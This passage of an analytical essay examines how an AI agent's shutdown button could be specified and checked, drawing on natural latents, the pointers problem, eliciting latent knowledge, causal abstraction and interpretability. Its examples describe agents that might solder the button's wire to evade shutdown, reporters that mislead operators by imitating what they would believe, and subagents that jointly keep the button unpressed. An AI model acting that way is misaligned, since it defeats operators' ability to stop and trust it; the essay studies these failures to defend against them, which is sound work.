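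The bound also depends on how the agents divide up the data. It grows with the number of observables, so treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observables gives a poor bound. Treating them as two batches of 500 should give a much better one.

### The button's contact as a natural latent

The same calculation works for the button, although this example uses invented numbers and does not appear in *Natural Latents*. X1 is the camera image, which shows the contact exactly, X2 is the register, and C is the candidate latent. C mediates perfectly because the image adds no information once C is known. Inferring C from the image involves no error, so the only error comes from inferring it from the register.

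Before observing anything, an agent has roughly 0.44 bits of uncertainty about C, which equals 1 on 9% of days. If the register reads "pressed" (9% of days), the chance that the contact is closed is 8 in 9, which leaves 0.50 bits. If it reads "unpressed" (91% of days), the chance is 1 in 91, which leaves 0.087 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.09 × 0.50 + 0.91 × 0.087, or about 0.125 bits.

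By the general bound, another agent's latent leaves at most about 0.25 bits of uncertainty about C, which is more than half of the original 0.44. The tighter bound is 0.125 bits, the uncertainty about C given the register alone. Once the other agent's latent is known, the register gives no further information about the image, and hence none about C. So the uncertainty about C given the latent equals the uncertainty given both the latent and the register, which can't exceed the uncertainty given the register alone. No better bound is possible, because the agent that uses R as its latent reaches this one exactly.

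Even the tighter bound leaves 29% of the original uncertainty, which is a lot for two variables that differ on only 2% of days. It leaves this much because presses are rare. The next table varies only how often the contact closes. The faults stay the same, with a missed press on 1% of days and a false signal on another 1%.

| Days with the contact closed | Uncertainty about C | Left once R is known | General bound |
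|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 9% | 0.44 bits | 0.125 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 0.10 bits | 0.20 bits |

In the last row the general bound is larger than the total uncertainty, so it guarantees nothing. An operator would presumably press a real shutdown button even less often than in that row. Two agents might agree about the button on 98% of days only because nobody presses it on most of them, which is weak evidence that they would agree when someone does.

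The calculation also gives no reason to prefer the contact to the register. Swapping C and R leaves every probability in the original table unchanged, so R is an approximate natural latent with exactly the same error. The dangerous case for the two-part agent, with one subagent going by the contact and the other by the register, is therefore well within what the theorem allows. (The theorem can't separate the operator's wish from the contact either.)

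Better evidence would tighten the guarantee. If X2 also included the reading from a second register on its own wire, with faults as common as the first's but independent of them, the uncertainty left about C would fall from 0.125 bits to about 0.05. Temperature works so well as a natural latent because every part of the gas contains an enormous number of molecules that all provide evidence about it. By contrast, the contact's state on a given day is a yes or no that leaves two or three traces.

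### When the wire is cut

The theorems also assume that both agents predict the same distribution of observables, and tampering changes this distribution. If someone solders the register to zero, its reading no longer carries any information about the contact, and the uncertainty about C given R rises from 0.125 bits to the full 0.44 bits. The camera and the register then share no information, so even an agent with no latent satisfies the mediation condition, and that agent has nothing to translate into C.

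The subagents may also stop agreeing if one knows about the solder and the other still relies on years of experience with a working wire. They will then give different probabilities to the contact being closed while the register reads zero. The exact theorems no longer apply to them, and the approximate versions apply only if the difference is small.

This is a serious limitation for a shutdown button, because an agent deciding whether to interfere with the wire compares futures in which the wire works with futures in which it doesn't. The observations from years of ordinary days support a shared variable only in the futures where the wire works. Yi and colleagues distinguish what observed variation reveals about latent structure from what that structure implies about unobserved conditions, and a shutdown button would need a good answer to the second question as well as the first.

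### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that captures everything two observables share, but a realistic world model has many latents, some of which matter to only a few observables. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with systems of latents. Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a guest asks one or more questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerks carry as little text as possible.

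Ordinary compression would put all the records into one dense volume, which the clerk would have to fetch for every question. Keeping a separate notebook for each question would repeat whatever the answers have in common. A good arrangement keeps shared material in shared notebooks, so the clerk can use the same notebook on differential equations for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. *Condensation and relevance* calls the resulting property "local relevance", meaning that a clerk can answer a typical question from a small part of the records.

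In the button example, a guest can ask what the camera shows, what the register reads, or both. The figures here are again newly calculated from the invented table. Suppose a shared notebook records the contact, C, and a second notebook, tagged only for the register, records whether there was a fault. A guest who asks both questions gets 0.56 bits of text, the minimum possible. A guest who asks only about the register also gets 0.56 bits, although 0.44 would have been enough. The waste is 0.125 bits, the same quantity that limited the natural-latent guarantee. Recording the register, R, in the shared notebook instead moves the waste to the camera question. Without a shared notebook, a guest who asks both questions gets 0.87 bits, a waste of 0.31. The theory therefore gives a reason to have a shared variable, but no reason to prefer the contact or the register.

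Eisenstat's main result is that any two arrangements that come close to the minimum for the same questions must roughly correspond, so people who organise the data well can translate between each other's concepts. For exact arrangements, the agreement between two natural latents is a special case. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* describes the correspondence in more detail, but without full proofs. If the latents are sufficiently distinct, each one in the first system pairs off with one in the second; otherwise, each latent is still determined by a small set of latents in the other system.

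The weaker version may be more realistic for a button. An agent might have no variable for "pressed" but have three or four, perhaps for a spring, a voltage and a finger, that together determine whether the button is pressed. A contract could refer to those variables, but its writer would have to combine them correctly.

The theory is at an early stage. In Eisenstat's worked example, each observation combines rolls of several biased dice, and the biases are the latents. He would like less artificial examples. Demski points out that a near-perfect arrangement isn't always possible, and that the theory accounts for the effort of fetching notebooks but not the effort of thinking about them. He also finds it hard to justify the rule that clerks fetch every tagged notebook, except by the results it makes possible.

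The two-part agent poses a further difficulty because the result compares arrangements made for the same questions, and those questions are best understood as whatever the agent wants to know. A subagent that cares only about work may want to know different things from one that cares only about shutting down. If so, condensation gives no reason to expect their concepts to match.

### How far the examples reach

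*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes writing on natural latents for reusing a few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and for too much hand-waving when connecting them to the mathematics. Fuzzy concepts like friendship or loyalty rarely come up, though much of the discussion of human values is about such concepts. The paper proposes trying each new piece of theory on a standard list of concepts, much as programmers run a set of tests on new code. The list begins with balls, one particular ball called Bluey, oranges and an enclosed gas, goes on to dogs and one particular dog, and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

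The complaint seems fair, and the button calculation gives it some support. Coins and gases suit the theory because they provide thousands of observations that are all informative about the same latent variable. A binary variable that rarely changes looks simpler, but the theory's guarantee for it is much weaker.

One commenter noted that dogs sort objects more by size and texture than people do, and wondered whether useful concepts depend on an agent's goals. The writer agreed that agents with different senses and goals will learn different concepts, but still hoped that some concepts are so useful that nearly every agent will learn them. Researchers have begun to test this idea by comparing the internal representations of trained networks.

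Another commenter proposed adding chairs to the list, and suspected that "chair" might not be a natural concept at all. Stools, recliners and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, but one person can sit on each of them. The closed contact of a particular button is more like the ball called Bluey, a definite physical thing that different observers can each check. But if "pressed" is meant to cover any request to shut down, whether by button, by voice or by pulling out the plug, it is more like "chair", because these requests are grouped by what people are trying to do.

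## Whether the learned variable is the one the operator means

The theorems on natural latents apply to a person's model as much as to a machine's. If the operator's idea of a press were an exact natural latent, any agent that met the theorems' conditions would have something in its model that determined it. But the contact (C) and the register (R) are equally good approximate candidates, and she is very unlikely to have meant both, so the theorems do not establish what she meant.

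### The pointers problem

People care about things they will never observe. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) mentions someone who went missing ten years ago. A friend may hope he has had a happy life since. She may never find out, and a comforting lie would not give her what she wants.

The operator can only frame her hope in terms of her own world model, which contains people and happiness. Both are latent variables, since only light reaches her eyes. Wentworth models such a person as choosing the action that maximises E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in her model, most of them latent. She acts on this estimate but cares about u(X) itself, so an AI system built to help her should raise u(X) and not merely her estimate of it. To do this, it must find out what X corresponds to outside her head.

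Sometimes X corresponds to nothing. A person might want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an assistant should do for that person. The *pointers problem* is to say which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

Suppose an AI system learns what people value by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country the news ignores. The pictures don't show it, so people rank that world as highly as one without it, but they mark down any world whose pictures include mass graves. The system ends up with the goal of keeping mass killings out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead would not solve the problem, because they can't foresee most of the consequences, and some actions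 don't fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern thinker's.

If the system plans with the person's model, it inherits her mistakes and may predict badly. But if it plans with its own, better model, the variables in her utility function may not appear there, in which case her goal is undefined.

A commentator on the essay imagined a society in which people explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. The commentator noted that if there are no ghosts, it may seem that nobody need worry about their happiness. If these people lost their belief, they would settle on some new way of living, but they don't trust in advance that it would be a good one. An assistant that predicted their reaction and acted on it would be ignoring that distrust. A critic replied that such minds are possible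 but contrived, because most of what a person values doesn't depend on ghosts. When she learns that there are none, she goes on protecting her family as before.

The commentator also gave the more familiar example of depression. Most people think of it as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. A system with the second model has no variable called "depression" to reduce. It shouldn't settle for convincing people that they are cured, and it would do poor work if it went back to the cruder model. The commentator suggested that it use the models that people have good reason, by their own standards, to believe track what they care about. For example, a patient may already trust a good psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed she is more than her own. The suggestion is attractive because she doesn't need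 to understand the better model, but it only replaces one problem with another, since her reasons for trust may be mistaken.

### How much of this applies to a button

The essay and the commentary between them raise several difficulties, and a button does not have all of them.

| Difficulty | The contact (C) | The operator's wish (W) |
|---|---|---|
| The thing may not exist in a better model | Hardly: any detailed model of the wall will imply whether two pieces of metal touch | Possibly: a better model of minds may have no single state of "wanting" |
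| People may be unable to work out its value | No: someone can go and look | Sometimes: she may not know what she would want if she understood the situation |
| Behaviour doesn't reveal which variable people mean | Yes | Yes |
| A system could satisfy people's estimate instead of the truth | Yes: it could change what they see | Yes: it could also change what they want |

Human welfare has all four difficulties, while the contact has only the two that arise from limited evidence. This is a good reason to prefer the contact to richer goals. Those two still cause trouble, because the days in the original table can't show whether the operator's instruction refers to C or W.

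Wentworth also points out that people can value things they have never thought about, because their models fill in details only when needed. This matters for a button once agents can build other agents. If the agent sets up a copy in a building the operator has never heard of, she presumably wants that copy to have a working button too, even though her model has no variable for it yet.

### A predictor and a reporter

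If the agent's model does contain the contact under some description, the operators would like to ask about it and get a true answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studied how to train a system to give such answers. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of that work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

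Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the vault through a camera, but a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The proposed safeguard works like this:

1. Train a *predictor*, which takes the observations so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the sensors will show.
2. Attach a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions in ordinary language.
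3. Train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
4. Use it on questions that they can't answer, and hope that it remains truthful.

The idea depends on the predictor containing information that it doesn't output. If it correctly predicts that the button's register will read "pressed" today and that a technician will find a corroded wire tomorrow, something inside it must represent that the signal is false.

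Suppose several people are allowed to press the button. One of them is on duty in a control room, where she can't see the button and relies on a panel that displays the register. A false signal reaches the register, the panel shows "pressed", and somebody asks the reporter, "Is the button pressed?"

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* finds the variables in the predictor that stand for the contact and turns their values into an answer. The *human simulator* uses the predictor only to determine what the panel will show, then infers what a person who saw it would believe.

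| Kind of day | Contact | Panel | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Open | Unpressed | No | No |
| Genuine press | Closed | Pressed | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine press, broken wire | Closed | Unpressed | Yes | No |
| False signal | Open | Pressed | No | Yes |

If the training questions come only from days when someone has inspected the wire and found it sound, both reporters get every answer right. If the questions come from a thousand ordinary days and the operator labels them from her panel, about twenty labels will be wrong. The human simulator will reproduce all twenty errors and score better. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because even perfect labels on easy days would not distinguish the two reporters.

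*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) points out that many reporters besides the human simulator could answer the training questions perfectly and still fall short of direct translation. For instance, a reporter might follow the panel unless the camera clearly contradicts it.

The difference matters most when people use the reporter to approve plans. Suppose a plan includes soldering the register to zero, and the operators ask whether anyone will press the button next month without the machine stopping. The panel will always show "unpressed", so the operator on duty would believe that nobody had pressed it. The human simulator therefore answers no, whereas the direct translator answers yes, so the operators can reject the plan.

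The operator does have to think to ask about the solder. If they ask only whether the button is pressed now, they learn nothing about the solder from a truthful "no". *Is ELK enough?* discusses the problem of judging plans even with a complete solution to ELK. Its examples are plans that falsify every sensor so that the readings look as though the system had done nothing.

### Attempts to favour the truthful reporter

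Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other looks for a conceivable situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible case, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the proposal. They set this standard because they fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

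One group of proposals improves the training data. An engineer could secretly send a false signal to the register and label that day "not pressed" herself. A reporter that copies the panel would get that day wrong. But another bad reporter might check for every trick a person could devise, and so pass all the engineer's tests. It would fail only when a false signal had a cause outside human understanding. The report gives the example of a program that repeatedly reads one memory location until neighbouring locations change, which looks harmless to people who don't know the physics.

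AI assistants could teach engineers about such faults so that they could stage these too. But the assistants might not keep up with the networks they explain, because training a network to predict well may take far less computation than training an assistant to explain what the network has learned. A future system might predict how a protein folds with a small fraction of the computation needed to explain why.

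People could also adopt the best predictive model as their own and use it to label days. In the worst case, that model has no variable for a contact or a button, so they can't say which days to label "pressed" and the original problem remains.

The engineer's tricks may help a lot with a button, since people understand switches and wires fairly well. The worst case assumes a fault that they don't understand.

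The other proposals keep the training questions and penalise some feature that a human simulator is likely to have. The simplest penalises complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, whereas a direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues object that if the predictor is large and strange enough, the translation could be more complex than the model of a person.

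The button case, which they don't discuss, has a more immediate weakness. A reporter can simulate an operator who believes her panel just by copying the register, and hardly any strategy is simpler. Giving the operator a camera and a telephone would help, because her beliefs would then depend on more evidence and be harder to imitate.

A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, since translation may take longer as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, and a clever set of hard training questions might make that advantage last.

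Another penalty uses the order of events. The contact closes before the register changes, so a predictor that works forwards in time will compute C before R. If reporters are penalized for using variables from late in the computation, one that reads C should score better than one that reads R. The report's counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera before it is clear whether he will steal anything. At that point the predictor's variables already imply that people will believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter can reduce its penalty by answering "safe" without using later ones.

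In the equivalent case for the button, a technician solders the register to zero in the morning, which settles the on-duty operator's belief for the day before anyone can press. This penalty can also overshoot. The wish W comes even earlier and matches C on every day in the table, so a reporter that stops early to save effort might stop at W.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors, because a human simulator works with any predictor that produces the same panel display, while a direct translator is specific to one. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers for all others. That description would be short if the predictor were simple, such as a model with a few physical laws and a great many atoms.

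The remaining proposal is to compare answers across many situations. Suppose damp weather raises the rate of false signals from 1% of days to 40%, and the predictor has learned this but the operators haven't. People still press the button on 9% of days, so the direct translator reports a press on 9% of damp days. The human simulator reports one on 48% of them (40% false signals and 8% genuine presses with a working wire). Anyone who compared the simulator's figures for damp and dry days would have reason to question why people seemed to press the button five times as often in damp weather.

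A bad reporter could evade this check by reporting only as many presses in damp weather as the operators would find believable. Christiano and colleagues suspect there is always a way to cheat such checks, but they say their argument is far from conclusive.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters in different ways and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that reports tampering when no person would have is probably not just simulating a person.

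### Later work

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to understand why the problem was hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested an easier version of the problem by introducing models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could usually recover the right answer regardless of the model's output. This is encouraging for everyday use, but the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, so the test is weaker evidence about questions whose answers nobody can check.

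A May 2025 post by David Matolcsi, listed in the online index *eliciting latent knowledge*, is about low probability estimation as an obstacle in the Alignment Research Center's theoretical agenda. An overview of the alignment problem from January 2025 and an overview of the field's open problems from August 2026 both still link to *The Pointers Problem*.

### Could a few clear cases settle all the others?

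Christiano and colleagues consider only what they call narrow questions, which have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what happened. One response to their report argued that even for these questions, no automatic method could extend a limited set of labelled cases with a guarantee of safety. In that argument, the reporter must be both *conservative*, never answering yes when the truth is no, and *helpful*, answering yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones that people can label.

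The next step in the argument is to apply the method repeatedly. People label the easy cases, and the method produces a reporter that is right about at least one more. They add the cases where it answers yes to the labelled set, train a new predictor and apply the method again. Every reporter is conservative, so no false yes enters the set, and the process can't stop while there are still cases to add. So a method that could safely go slightly beyond its labels could apparently be extended to every case.

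This requires a suitable new predictor at every stage, and the argument's proponents did not prove that the process would finish. They presented it as a step towards an impossibility result they had not yet found. They doubted the conclusion because some of the later cases require deciding what a word should cover.

Their example was a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers could sensibly have extended the categories to include this person in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. Labels that record only who holds a licence contain no information about those purposes, so it is hard to see how any method could learn the purposes from the labels.

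A commenter replied that the reporter could answer only the clear cases and call the rest ambiguous, and a planner could keep to plans that get a clear yes. Another thought that the argument moved from cases with objective answers to cases in which the meaning of the question is open. The assumption that the method can always take another step is much less believable for the second kind, so a strange conclusion is unsurprising.

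The proponents answered that knowing where to stop also requires knowing what people value. They imagined robotic surgery that turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image. The dog would seem healthy, but it would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Rotating either one would do no harm. Geometry alone does not show that mirroring goes too far for the dog.

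For a button, the commenters' reply works fairly well because one of the two errors is much safer than the other. The operators could ask, "Is the button certainly unpressed?" and have the machine stop unless the answer is yes. A false yes would leave the machine running after a press, while an unnecessary "ambiguous" would only interrupt its work. A reporter with access only to the register could never answer yes, since the contact is closed on 1 in 91 of the days when the register reads "unpressed". With a camera on the contact, it could answer yes on most days.

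But a case like the mirrored dog can also arise with the button. Suppose a refit moves the shutdown control to a touchscreen and leaves the old button on the wall. The button's contact now always stays open, so "certainly unpressed" is always true, even while people tap the screen and the machine keeps running. The reporter could flag this case as ambiguous only if it had information about what the button was for.

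### What the operator means

Some of the disagreements between W, C and R have a clear answer. On a day with a false signal, the operator would say that nobody had pressed the button, and she could prove it by taking someone to look. On a day with a broken wire, she would say that she had pressed it and the machine hadn't responded. W and C have the right value on both days, but R has the wrong one, so R isn't what she means, even if it is what her engineers wrote down.

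The cleaner who leans on the button while dusting is a harder case. The operator might say that the cleaner pressed it by accident, which follows C, and that the machine shouldn't have stopped, which follows W. Her answer might well depend on the machine. She would probably want the button on an industrial saw to work whoever hit it and for whatever reason, but she might prefer a computer halfway through a month's calculation to keep running.

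Christiano and colleagues suggest handling borderline cases by asking why things look as they do. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece with matching parts, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. Similarly, a sensor usually reads "pressed" because someone wanted the machine off and pushed the button, and the signal arrived. If a reporter instead output "the contact is closed because the cleaner leaned on it", the operator would have everything she needed, and the reporter would not have to classify the event as a press or not. The agent does have to treat it as one or the other, because it must either stop or carry on.

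There may be no fact about which it should do until someone asks the operator. She gave the instruction with ordinary days in mind and may not have had any view about cleaners. If someone asks her afterwards, her answer may be a new decision, like the organisers' decision about the foreign pilot, and it might depend on how much work she lost in the shutdown.

An operator who has never chosen between W and C has still ruled out R. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. Their concept of miasma is too poor for every question about it to have an answer. But if someone poisoned the guests at a party, it would be a mistake to attribute the guests' illness to miasma.

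Both remaining candidates are vague in borderline cases. The contacts of a mechanical switch bounce, so one push may open and close them several times within a few milliseconds. Engineers choose how long a signal must last to count as a press. No similar convention exists for wishes. Two operators may disagree, or one may press the button because she misread a dial and regret it a moment later.

None of this would matter on the days in the table, because W and C always match. It matters more for an agent that plans by simulating do(C = 1), because most of the days it simulates are like the cleaner's, and the operator may not have had a meaning in mind for such days.

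## What it means to suppose that the button is pressed

To suppose that the button is pressed, an agent can set the operator's wish (W), the contact (C) or the register (R). The choice matters a great deal for the two-part agent, because its work subagent plans under do(unpressed) and its shutdown subagent plans under do(pressed).

The table compares seeing "pressed" in the register with the three ways of supposing it.

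| What the agent sees or supposes | Operator wants the machine off | Contact is closed | Register reads "pressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees R = 1 | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| do(R = 1) | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| do(C = 1) | 9% | 100% | 89% |
| do(W = 1) | 100% | 100% | 89% |

In another invented example, the machine runs the ventilation in a workshop, and somebody has to open the windows whenever it stops. An operator who wants the machine off will be ready to open them. A shutdown subagent that supposes do(W = 1) therefore leaves the windows to her and works on making the wire more reliable, since it fails to transmit 11% of her presses. If the subagent supposes do(C = 1), it still works on the wire, but on 91% of the days it imagines, nobody has asked for a shutdown and nobody is near the windows, so it will also want an alarm to fetch someone. If it supposes do(R = 1), it will want the alarm and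 ignore the wire.

Each plan suits the day the subagent imagines. But on real days when the register reads "pressed", the operator wants the machine off 89% of the time, so most of the alarms would alert someone who is already standing at the window.

### Ambiguous interventions

Medical researchers met a similar difficulty with cholesterol. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that some diet trials found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it, and a diet can raise the total by raising either one.

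Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous when fixing a variable's value leaves open the values of the underlying variables that affect the outcome. In their invented example, total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one of LDL and HDL is high. The chance of heart disease is 80% if LDL is the high one and 10% if HDL is. The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium therefore depends on which kind is high. A doctor asked to predict it could give both figures, average them using her beliefs about how the treatment works, or say that she can't tell. A randomised trial would give her only one figure and wouldn't show her that a different drug might have produced the other.

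The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and a medium total then gives a 30% chance of heart disease however the doctor achieves it. But the effect on a disease that HDL alone causes is still ambiguous. The same intervention can therefore have a well-defined effect on one disease and an ambiguous effect on another.

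The same is true of an agent with a crude variable "pressed" that equals 1 if the contact is closed or the register reads "pressed". Assume that the machine stops whenever the register reads "pressed". If someone closes the contact, the machine stops on 89% of days. If someone closes the contact while the wire is broken, it never stops, and if someone writes "pressed" into the register, it always does. All three actions set the crude variable to 1, and none of them changes the 9% chance that the operator wants the machine off. An agent that supposes only that the crude variable is set to 1 can therefore work out how likely she is to want the machine off, but not how likely it is to stop.

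### When two routes must agree

A high-level variable such as "pressed" or "temperature" can still be a proper target for an intervention, and Rubenstein and colleagues give a formal condition. They start with a detailed causal model, a less detailed one, a rule for summarising detailed states, and a list of the interventions that someone might make. There are then two ways to predict an intervention's effect:

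1. Intervene in the detailed model, then summarise the result.
2. Find the corresponding intervention in the summary model and make it there.

The summary model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if both routes give the same probabilities for every intervention on the list. If τ is the summarising rule and ω is the matching of interventions, then τ(X) under do(i) must have the same distribution as Y under do(ω(i)) for every i. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) calls two such models causally consistent.

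Every intervention in the summary model must also have a counterpart in the detailed one, so that someone could carry it out, and the matching must preserve how interventions build on each other. Suppose a summary keeps only the sum of two quantities, one of which is 1 unless an intervention changes it. Setting the other to 0 makes the sum 1. Setting both to 0 extends that intervention, but in the summary the two interventions appear to conflict, because the first fixes the sum at 1 and the second fixes it at 0.

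Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, changing the average of many small causes has a definite result for the average of their effects if every cause has the same total effect. LDL and HDL have opposite effects on the heart, so changing their sum has no definite effect on it.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out a stricter condition in 2019, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) restates. The detailed variables must divide into separate blocks, one for each high-level variable, though some may be left over. Each high-level variable must depend only on its own block, and the two routes must agree for interventions on whole blocks.

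The button example can be summarized with only two variables, "pressed" and "stops". The next table shows how two meanings of "pressed" apply to three actions someone might take.

| Action | "Pressed" means the contact | "Pressed" means the register |
|---|---|---|
| Push the button | Routes agree: the machine stops on 89% of days | No match: the push makes "pressed" true on only 89% of days, and no do() has that effect |
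| Cut the wire, then push the button | Routes disagree: the summary predicts a stop on 89% of days, and the machine never stops | Routes agree, but the push counts as do(unpressed) |
| Write "pressed" into the register | Routes disagree: the summary predicts a stop on 9% of days, and the machine always stops | Routes agree: the machine always stops |

Neither meaning passes all three tests. The contact passes if pushing the button is the only action on the list. More generally, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a model without causal loops, a summary can leave out any variable that no intervention on the list acts on directly. An operator who only pushes buttons can therefore leave the wire out of the summary. An agent with a soldering iron can also alter the wire, so its list is longer and the operator's summary is no longer exact for that agent.

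Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their examples would fail with larger sets of interventions. This is a problem for a shutdown button, because a more capable agent can do more things to the wall, and each is a new way for the operator's word "pressed" to become ambiguous. Rubenstein and colleagues also suggest requiring the routes to agree only approximately, but cutting the wire and writing to the register do not agree even approximately. The simplest remedy in this example is to keep C and R as separate variables and say which one the instruction means.

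### Finding the variable inside a network

These tests assume that somebody knows which detailed variables to summarise. In a neural network the detailed variables are activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and none of them has a label. A method called distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, tests a guess about how the network works. For the button it would go as follows:

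1. Write down a simple algorithm with a variable for "contact closed".
2. Recode one layer's activations with a reversible map, and assign part of the result to that variable.
3. Run the network on a day with a press and on a day without one. Copy the assigned part from the first run into the second, undo the recoding, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

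Training adjusts the map to make these matches as frequent as possible. The proportion of matches on new test cases is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A high score seems to show that the network contains the variable and uses it as the algorithm does.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such a score means little if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. Under five assumptions, an unlimited map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and have some state that produces each possible output. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must perform the task correctly. The map can then work much like a lookup table, identifying the input from the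 activations and picking a state that produces the output the algorithm requires.

In their experiments, they went further than the theorem and also found matches in networks that could not perform the task. One task is to decide, given two pairs of items, whether the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. With a flexible map, they achieved over 80% accuracy on a small network whose weights were still random.

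The other task used Pythia, a family of language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But flexible maps reached 100% accuracy even on randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start.

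Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way. But they may find variables that aren't there if they allow any map.

Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's real ability, although they could not give a formal reason for preferring those maps. A map that had looked successful scored poorly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. It would therefore be sensible to train a map for the button on ordinary presses and test it on unfamiliar faults.

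*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some further support to linear maps. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although some small networks trained on special tasks do. Sutter and colleagues read the evidence differently and cite several studies of concepts that networks seem to encode non-linearly.

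Linear maps can be misleading too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear map that joins two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. For example, a language model might make verbs agree with their subjects in number. If someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but connects it to nothing further on, a linear map can still link this neuron to the direction that controls the verb. Swapping a man for a woman under that map then changes "is" to "are", as though the model followed a rule that women take plural verbs.

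They found such a map for a real Pythia model with no added neuron, and another for Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The Llama map seemed to locate the variable for carrying a one, because swapping its value changed the tens digit as it should. But when they removed the two dimensions the map picked out, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model hardly uses those dimensions, since a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

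The equivalent for a button would be to combine a direction that distinguishes days when the contact is closed with a direction that makes the network predict a shutdown. Setting this combined "variable" would reliably change the prediction, and the designers might conclude that they had implemented do(C = 1). If the network never uses the two directions together, the designers would have built a new connection instead of finding the contact in the network's model.

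### The lottery

Even if the designers have found the right variable, they still have to make the agent plan with do() rather than by conditioning. An objection in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal shows how much this choice matters.

Someone has entered an AI system in a lottery for paperclips, which the work subagent values. If the system wins, it also gains control of its shutdown button. There are three equally likely scenarios:

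- The system loses and the button is pressed. Both subagents score 0.
- The system loses and the button stays up. Both subagents score 0.
- The system wins. The work subagent scores 6 and the shutdown subagent scores −6.

The only decision is whether to press the button after a win. If the subagents plan by conditioning, the work subagent averages over the scenarios in which the button is not pressed, and the shutdown subagent averages over those in which it is. Not pressing the button after a win therefore includes the win in the work subagent's average and excludes it from the shutdown subagent's.

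| Subagent and method | Press after a win | Leave the button up after a win |
|---|---|---|
| Work, given unpressed | 0 | (0 + 6)/2 = 3 |
| Shutdown, given pressed | (0 − 6)/2 = −3 | 0 |
| Work, do(unpressed) | (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2 | 2 |
| Shutdown, do(pressed) | (0 + 0 − 6)/3 = −2 | −2 |

Under conditioning both subagents gain 3 points by agreeing to leave the button up, so the veto gives no protection. Under do() neither gains anything. The supposition fixes the button's state in all three scenarios without changing how likely each one is, and so the decision about the button makes no difference. (The last two rows are a new calculation, which assumes that the scores depend on the lottery and not on the button itself.)

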